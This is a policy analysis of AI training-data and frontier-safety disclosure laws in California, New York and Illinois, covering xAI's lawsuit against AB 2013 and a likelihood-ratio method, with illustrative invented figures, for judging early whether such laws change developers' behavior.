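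Lawmakers softened AB 2013 before they passed it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the requirement changed from "a description" of the training data to "a high-level summary". Lawmakers also let companies report the number of data points in general ranges. The act contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, under which it later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the act.

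OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted documents when Shen and colleagues wrote, soon after the law took effect. OpenAI's was short and listed broad types of sources, such as public data, data from partners and information from users. Google posted one brief statement for generative AI services ranging from advertising to YouTube and Gemini, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic posted the most detailed document and tried to address every required topic. But Shen and colleagues judged none of the three specific enough to protect copyright or personal data, or to lead companies to change how they train models.

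For example, an illustrator who reads Google's statement learns that the company may have trained on copyrighted work, but not whether it used any particular drawing, because AB 2013 doesn't require a list of individual works. In January 2026, the same three companies had apparently not yet published summaries in the EU's more detailed format. They may have met California's requirement sooner because it was easier, or because California could act immediately while the EU couldn't yet impose fines.

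A false or incomplete training-data summary is much harder to detect than a missing one, which anyone can notice. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can learn from a document without reproducing it, so questioning the model won't reveal everything in its training data. A complaint is more likely to come from someone who supplied or labeled the data.

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can demand more detail than the statute requires. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, published over 17 years, among its training data. A federal judge said this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Copyright holders can use a lawsuit to investigate what a general summary leaves out, but only if they can afford one and their claim is strong enough to reach that stage.

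### Whether xAI's lawsuit shows that AB 2013 matters

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, that having to reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of its property, and that the law is too vague.

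In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of AB 2013 while the case continued. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 but had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so neither outcome would necessarily end the case.

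AB 2013 appears to place little burden on xAI at present if California accepts summaries as general as the one xAI posted. Popular AI describes that summary as naming broad groups of data, much like OpenAI's. California told the court that the law calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The suit doesn't prove that the burden is larger, although a company has little reason to fight a law that places no burden on it.

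The company may be more worried about what California could demand later. It says even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. During the appeal, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The suit may therefore be better evidence of the law's potential effect than of its effect so far.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI could sue because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. A state can do that without intending to enforce the law, so the court's decision to hear the case doesn't show that enforcement was likely. A company asking a court to block a law also has an incentive to exaggerate the harm, because the court will consider it when deciding.

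xAI may also want a precedent that protects it from other laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting AB 2013, told Transformer it was plausible to say that xAI opposes all government disclosure requirements for AI. Such a precedent can make a law worth fighting even if the law itself changes almost nothing. If xAI loses and its later summaries don't become more specific, the suit was probably more about future rules than the current duty.

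A broad win for xAI could affect SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The company wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to prove that AB 2013 serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Bernal applied a less demanding test, and California wants a still more lenient one, the kind courts often use for factual disclosures about products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports a relaxed standard. The AB 2013 supporters Transformer interviewed thought xAI was unlikely to win, but even the test Bernal applied would give companies a stronger basis for challenging disclosure laws.

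### Detection, enforcement and coverage compared

| | Local Law 144 | Illinois biometric law | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can detect a breach? | Few people outside the employer, because a missing audit may be legal | People whose data the company collected, if they notice | Anyone, if the summary is missing; few outsiders, if it is false |
| Who can act? | The city; job seekers can't sue under the law itself | Anyone whose rights the company violated | Probably the Attorney General, and private plaintiffs who lost money or property, through the Unfair Competition Law |
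| Does the company decide whether the law covers it? | Largely, by judging how much weight it gives the software | At first, but a plaintiff can ask a court to decide | Usually not, because the law covers most public generative AI systems |
| Clearest response | Few visible audits; one employer says it stopped using the software | Companies withdrew or changed products | Companies posted short, general summaries |

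The evidence of changed conduct is strongest for the Illinois law. A person usually knows when an employer has scanned their fingerprint and can sue without waiting for an official to act. But the Illinois law has been in force much longer than the other two, and its duty to obtain consent goes further than a duty to publish a document. Comparing the three laws therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from private lawsuits.

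AB 2013 leaves companies less room than Local Law 144 to decide that they aren't covered, but it largely lets them choose how much to disclose. A city or state that fixed Local Law 144's coverage problem could still get audits too vague to help job seekers unless it also set a clear standard for what the audits must contain.

### How far the lessons apply to frontier developers

Coverage is a smaller problem for frontier safety laws than for Local Law 144, because they apply to a few well-known companies, defined by computing power and revenue. Outsiders can't measure a training run exactly, but they don't have to guess which of thousands of employers use a certain kind of software. Incident reports raise a similar problem, because a developer must first decide whether an event meets the legal definition. A lack of reports is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a lack of hiring audits.

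Illinois's private lawsuits would be harder to copy, because they work when particular people can show that a company took their data without consent. A dangerous test inside an AI company may put many people at risk without injuring anyone, so people outside the company might not know about it or have a personal claim. Employees are more likely to know, but SB 53 lets certain employees sue only over retaliation. A legislature could let a private person sue on the government's behalf, as the federal False Claims Act does for fraud against the government. That person would still need evidence from inside the company.

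Companies could also withdraw a minor feature from Illinois without losing much revenue. A frontier developer's most capable model may be its main source of revenue, so the developer has more reason to fight a law in court, or to comply as cheaply as possible, before withdrawing the model. And keeping a model out of one state wouldn't stop the developer from training or testing it elsewhere.

State laws are harder to apply to such activities than to products sold to residents. In 2022, a federal judge in Washington State ruled against Illinois residents who had sued Microsoft and Amazon over a dataset containing their faces. The companies had obtained the dataset for research, and the judge found too little connection between their conduct and Illinois. This is less of an obstacle for California because several leading developers are based there.

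Of these laws, AB 2013 is the most relevant to SB 53 because it covers many of the same companies. Experience with it suggests that frontier developers will publish a required document on time but reveal little if the law lets them stay general. A safety framework can still constrain a developer more than a training-data summary does, because SB 53 penalizes large developers that don't follow their frameworks, while a summary mostly describes what a company has already done.

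## How to tell early whether a law will change behavior

Properly evaluating a law can take years, but a legislator considering an amendment or a company setting its budget needs an estimate sooner. Evidence about a law's likely effect starts to appear while lawmakers are still negotiating the bill. A binding law makes developers do something they would otherwise have avoided, while a symbolic law does not. Evidence helps distinguish the two only if it is more likely to appear under one than the other.

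The table lists twelve signs in roughly the order they appear. The percentages are invented to show how the method works, and readers should replace them with their own judgments.

| Sign | Chance under a binding law | Chance under a symbolic law | Ratio if it appears | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before passage** | | | | |
| Lawmakers remove a duty that outsiders could have checked | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 3 |
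| The enforcer gets its own source of money | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
| The main industry opponents stop objecting | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 2 |
| **Between passage and the start date** | | | | |
| The enforcer hires several people with technical skills | 70% | 35% | 2 | 0.46 |
| Officials issue rules or forms that ask for more than the statute does | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Lawmakers postpone the main duty | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
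| A company sues to block the law | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.75 |
| Companies revise their documents | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| **In the first year** | | | | |
| The enforcer formally demands information | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Developers use the reporting channel | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| A developer delays or withholds a release because of the law | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.72 |
| The enforcer imposes a first penalty | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 |

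A ratio above 1 favors the view that the law binds, and a ratio below 1 favors the view that it is symbolic. For example, a formal demand for information is three times as likely under a binding law as under a symbolic one (60%/20%). If the first year passes without one, the ratio is 0.5 (40%/80%). It is best to judge each duty separately, because officials may enforce registration strictly but never check a safety framework.

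### Before a law passes

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version passed in June banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and separately required them to put safeguards in place. DLA Piper (2025) expected the amendment to remove the ban but was unsure whether the safeguards requirement would survive. The final text contains neither the ban nor the safeguards requirement.

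Either duty could have stopped a release, so removing them made the law less likely to constrain developers. But the same agreement also created the state office that now oversees developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An evaluator who recorded only the deleted duties would have missed the new enforcement office.

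Funding for a law is a better sign if it doesn't depend on next year's budget. New York and Illinois both divide the cost of administering their laws among large developers, and Illinois can also recover a shortfall from earlier years. In both states, the agency that receives companies' filings collects this money. The Attorney General has to bring the main penalty cases, so an evaluator should check separately whether that office has enough money to do so.

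When a company stops objecting to a bill, the reason is often in the latest amendments, which may have made the bill harmless to the company or fixed a real problem while leaving the main duties alone. It also matters which version of the bill a company objected to. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the office of Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, said the bill had succeeded despite millions of dollars in lobbying by big tech companies. This suggests that companies expected the June 2025 version to burden them, but lawmakers replaced that text in March 2026.

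The lopsided votes for Illinois's SB 315 are weak evidence about whether it will change behavior, because legislators readily vote for harmless bills and for strict ones that voters like.

### Between passage and the start date

New York's oversight office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler. EconoTimes reported in mid-November that the Attorney General's new AI unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, was still hiring.

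The size of that unit could mislead an evaluator. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also work on privacy, online scams, chatbots' responses to suicidal users, and intimate images shared without consent. A more useful number is the count of staff who work on the RAISE Act and can understand a developer's test results.

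A shortage of such people can weaken even a strict duty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to have CAISI, the federal testing center, evaluate frontier models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The test would therefore bind developers only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. The portal is weak evidence that the law will change behavior, because any law that requires registration needs a form. Requirements that officials could have left out would be stronger evidence. For example, DIGIT could require more information after a critical safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, Scott Singer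 and colleagues expect California's early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, to shape the state's approach for years.

Unsettled definitions are a bad sign. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents that companies must report.

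Postponing enforcement is a weak sign that a law is symbolic, and weaker still if officials use the time to prepare. Morrison Foerster notes that the amended RAISE Act delayed enforcement until January 2027, which gave the state time to set up DIGIT. A further delay after DIGIT had its staff and forms would be harder to justify.

A developer that sues over a law probably expects the law to burden it, although xAI's suit over California's training-data law may have more to do with future laws. A federal lawsuit against a state is weaker evidence of a burden on companies, because the federal government could sue over a law that developers find easy to obey. The Trump administration, for example, created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its policy.

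Lawsuits and federal bills also affect whether a state law survives. Critics of the Great American AI Act, a draft in Congress, say it would preempt state AI laws. An evaluator should estimate the chance that a law stays in force separately from the chance that it binds developers while in force. If the first is 80% and the second is 75%, the chance that the law both survives and binds developers is 60%.

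Most companies revise their documents before a deadline whether or not they plan to change their tests, so the ratio for revisions is only 1.5. The ratio should be higher if a revision adds a promise that matches a requirement found in no other law.

### In the first year

A formal demand for information takes work and may start a dispute, so officials who only want to appear active have little reason to send one. Asking how a company isolates dangerous models during tests is better evidence of intent to enforce the law than sending a reminder about a missing form. The EU's AI Office sent both kinds of request within months of gaining the power to fine.

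The reporting channel is working if officials learn things from it that they couldn't have read in the news. The number of reports is a poor measure of this. In New York and Illinois, the public can also report critical safety incidents, so a high total might include few reports from developers. A total of zero may only mean that the definition of an incident is narrow, as California found in 2026.

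The best early evidence that a law will change behavior is a costly act by a developer. The clearest example would be postponing a profitable release because a legally required test is unfinished. Few symbolic laws would lead to this, but it would be uncommon in the first year even under a binding law, and a company might not announce its reason. An evaluator who finds no such case should therefore only slightly lower the estimated chance that the law will change behavior.

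How much we can learn from a first penalty depends on which duty the developer violated. If a large developer paid New York $30,000 for registering a month late, at $1,000 a day, we would know that the state enforces registration, but not whether anyone had read the company's safety framework.

### Combining the signs

Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a law has a one-in-four chance of binding developers. That is the same as odds of 1 to 3. The evaluator then multiplies the odds by the ratio for each sign:

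new odds = old odds × ratio

| Sign | Ratio | Odds afterward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Funded enforcer | 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Formal information demand | 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Revised company documents | 1.5 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 3 divided by 4, or 75%. This result depends heavily on the starting odds. If the evaluator had started at 1 to 9, the same three signs would have led to even odds, or 50%. The evaluator can reasonably base the starting odds on how often similar laws have changed conduct.

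This calculation assumes that the signs are independent among binding laws, and also among symbolic ones, so the presence of one sign doesn't make another more likely. That is doubtful here, because an office with money is more likely to send demands, and a company that receives one will probably tidy up its documents before replying.

Suppose that funded enforcers send a demand under 70% of binding laws and 35% of symbolic ones. (This fits the table if unfunded enforcers do so under 20% and 10%.) Once the evaluator has counted the funding, the demand has a ratio of 2 instead of 3. Suppose also that nearly every company that receives a demand revises its documents, whichever kind of law it is. The revisions then have a ratio of about 1, and the sum becomes

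1/3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4/3

Odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of 57%. Treating the linked signs as independent inflated the result by 18 percentage points.

The error can be larger when an evaluator counts each company separately. If five companies revise their frameworks and each revision multiplies the odds by 1.5, together they multiply the odds by 7.6 and raise the probability from 25% to 72%. But if all five companies were only meeting the same deadline, the revisions amount to one sign, and the probability should rise only to 33%. To avoid this error, an evaluator can ask how much more likely each new sign is under a binding law, given everything already counted. If that is too hard to estimate, a cruder method is to group signs that share a cause and count only the strongest in each group.

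The calculation should also include missing signs. If the enforcer has money but sends no demand in the first year, the ratio for the missing demand is 0.46 (30/65). Together, the funding and the lack of a demand put the probability at 24%, almost the same as the starting value.

### Misleading signs

A company may endorse a bill because it already does what the bill requires, because its rivals would find compliance harder, or because it fears something stricter. Anthropic gave the first reason when it endorsed SB 53. An endorsement is better evidence that the law will change behavior if the company admits it will have to make expensive changes.

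**Compliance hiring.** Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer protection law. They reported in 2006 that companies had often put compliance systems in place only partly and half-heartedly, though enforcement by the regulator led companies to do more. Using the same survey, they later found that companies with formal systems managed compliance somewhat better in practice, but that managers' values and available resources also mattered. The companies reported on their own conduct, so they may have looked better in the survey than they were.

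A new compliance department at an AI developer is therefore weak evidence that a law will change behavior. *The Cambridge Handbook of Compliance* (2021), edited by Benjamin van Rooij and Daniel Sokol, treats compliance as the interaction between rules and behavior. On that view, an evaluator has to check whether engineers now run tests they used to skip. It would also help to know whether the compliance staff can delay a release, and whether they ever have.

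It is more useful to count the promises in a safety framework that are specific enough for an enforcer to draft a complaint about than to measure the framework's length. A company can triple the length by describing its procedures in general terms. If a framework grows from 20 pages to 60 but still contains only four such promises, the Attorney General has gained very little to enforce.

A regulator may have imposed no penalties because every company obeys the law or because nobody checks. The number of investigations it has opened and documents it has examined would help to distinguish the two, but the quality of the checks also matters, as New York City's review of hiring audits showed.

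### What to record before January 1, 2027

New York's main duties start on January 1, 2027. Illinois's whistleblower rules start the same day, as do its requirements that large developers register and pay fees. Incident reporting in Illinois apparently starts then too, since the text from the Illinois General Assembly sets no later date for it. Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later.

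Both laws will be hard to evaluate because SB 53 already applies to the same companies. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws together amount to a national standard, which leaves almost no large American developers outside them for comparison. New York's legislature also found that the major developers were publishing frameworks before any state required it, so the fact that a developer has a framework in January 2027 won't be evidence that the RAISE Act changed its behavior.

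An evaluator should concentrate on what the laws add to California's: detailed frameworks and DIGIT's rulemaking power in New York, the yearly audit in Illinois, and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports in both. A useful baseline would take six steps:

1. Save a dated copy of every large developer's framework and its latest model reports. Mark the vague passages that New York's requirement for detail ought to change.
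2. List the companies that should register, so that a missing one is noticeable.
3. Record which outside organizations test each developer's models and what they may see. This is the baseline for Illinois's audits.
4. Record how long developers took to disclose the incidents of 2026 after discovering them.
5. Count the people assigned to these laws at DIGIT, in the two attorneys general's offices and at Illinois's emergency management agency.
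6. Write down the odds that each law will bind developers, and the ratio for each result that might appear. An evaluator who does this beforehand will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

### What to check after 3, 12 and 24 months

| | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (April 2027) | Have all the expected developers registered? Has DIGIT received the first quarterly summaries of internal risks? Which vague passages have become specific? | Is every expected developer on the state's public list? Do employees have an anonymous way to report dangers? |
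| 12 months (January 2028) | Has DIGIT issued a rule or questioned a framework? Do developers disclose incidents faster than in 2026? Does the first state report contain anything new? | Did lawmakers keep the 2028 start date? Do the new frameworks promise more than the California versions? Have developers started hiring auditors? |
| 24 months (January 2029) | Has the Attorney General brought a case? Have developers weakened any promises they made in 2027? | What did the auditors examine, and what did they find? Did developers change their practices afterward? |

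New York and Illinois both exempt the risk summaries and incident reports from their public records laws, so an evaluator can't read them. The agencies could still publish how many they received. New York's yearly reports begin in January 2028, and Illinois must produce its first by January 1, 2029.

The evaluator should set thresholds in advance for which results would count against the view that a law binds and which would count against the view that it is symbolic. These thresholds are a matter of judgment.

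| | Evidence against "it binds" | Evidence against "it is symbolic" |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, by January 2028 | Frameworks match the California versions, the vague passages remain, and DIGIT has neither issued a rule nor questioned a company | Two or more developers replace vague promises with testable ones, or one delays a release in order to comply |
| SB 315, by mid-2029 | Auditors compared documents with other documents, and no developer changed a practice | An auditor finds that a developer broke its framework, and the developer changes its conduct instead of rewriting the promise |

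An empty incident report from either state should count for neither view, because both laws use the same narrow definitions as California's.

A low count could also mean that developers are reporting under a federal rule instead. Both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. In New York, a developer that uses this option must still send DIGIT a copy of each report. Illinois doesn't require copies, but it can accept a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits.

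Illinois's act gives a developer 30 days to publish the results after receiving an audit, but it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company that hired its first auditor in December 2028 might have nothing to publish until well into 2029, so the lack of a report in January wouldn't prove a breach.

When the reports appear, their sections on method will be more useful than their conclusions. Each report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. A developer may restrict note-taking or make the auditor read documents on its premises, which could limit how closely the auditor can check test results. An auditor could tell whether the company followed its framework by interviewing engineers and comparing the dates of tests with the date of release, but not by reading only its policies, even if the report concludes that the company "substantially complied".

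Other states may start requiring audits before the first results from Illinois arrive. In May 2026, Gounardes introduced a bill to add third-party verification to New York's law (New York State Senate, 2026). StateScoop reports that in September, Governor Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a system for independent audits of AI models. If either state requires audits by 2028, it will be harder to credit a change in conduct to Illinois's law alone.
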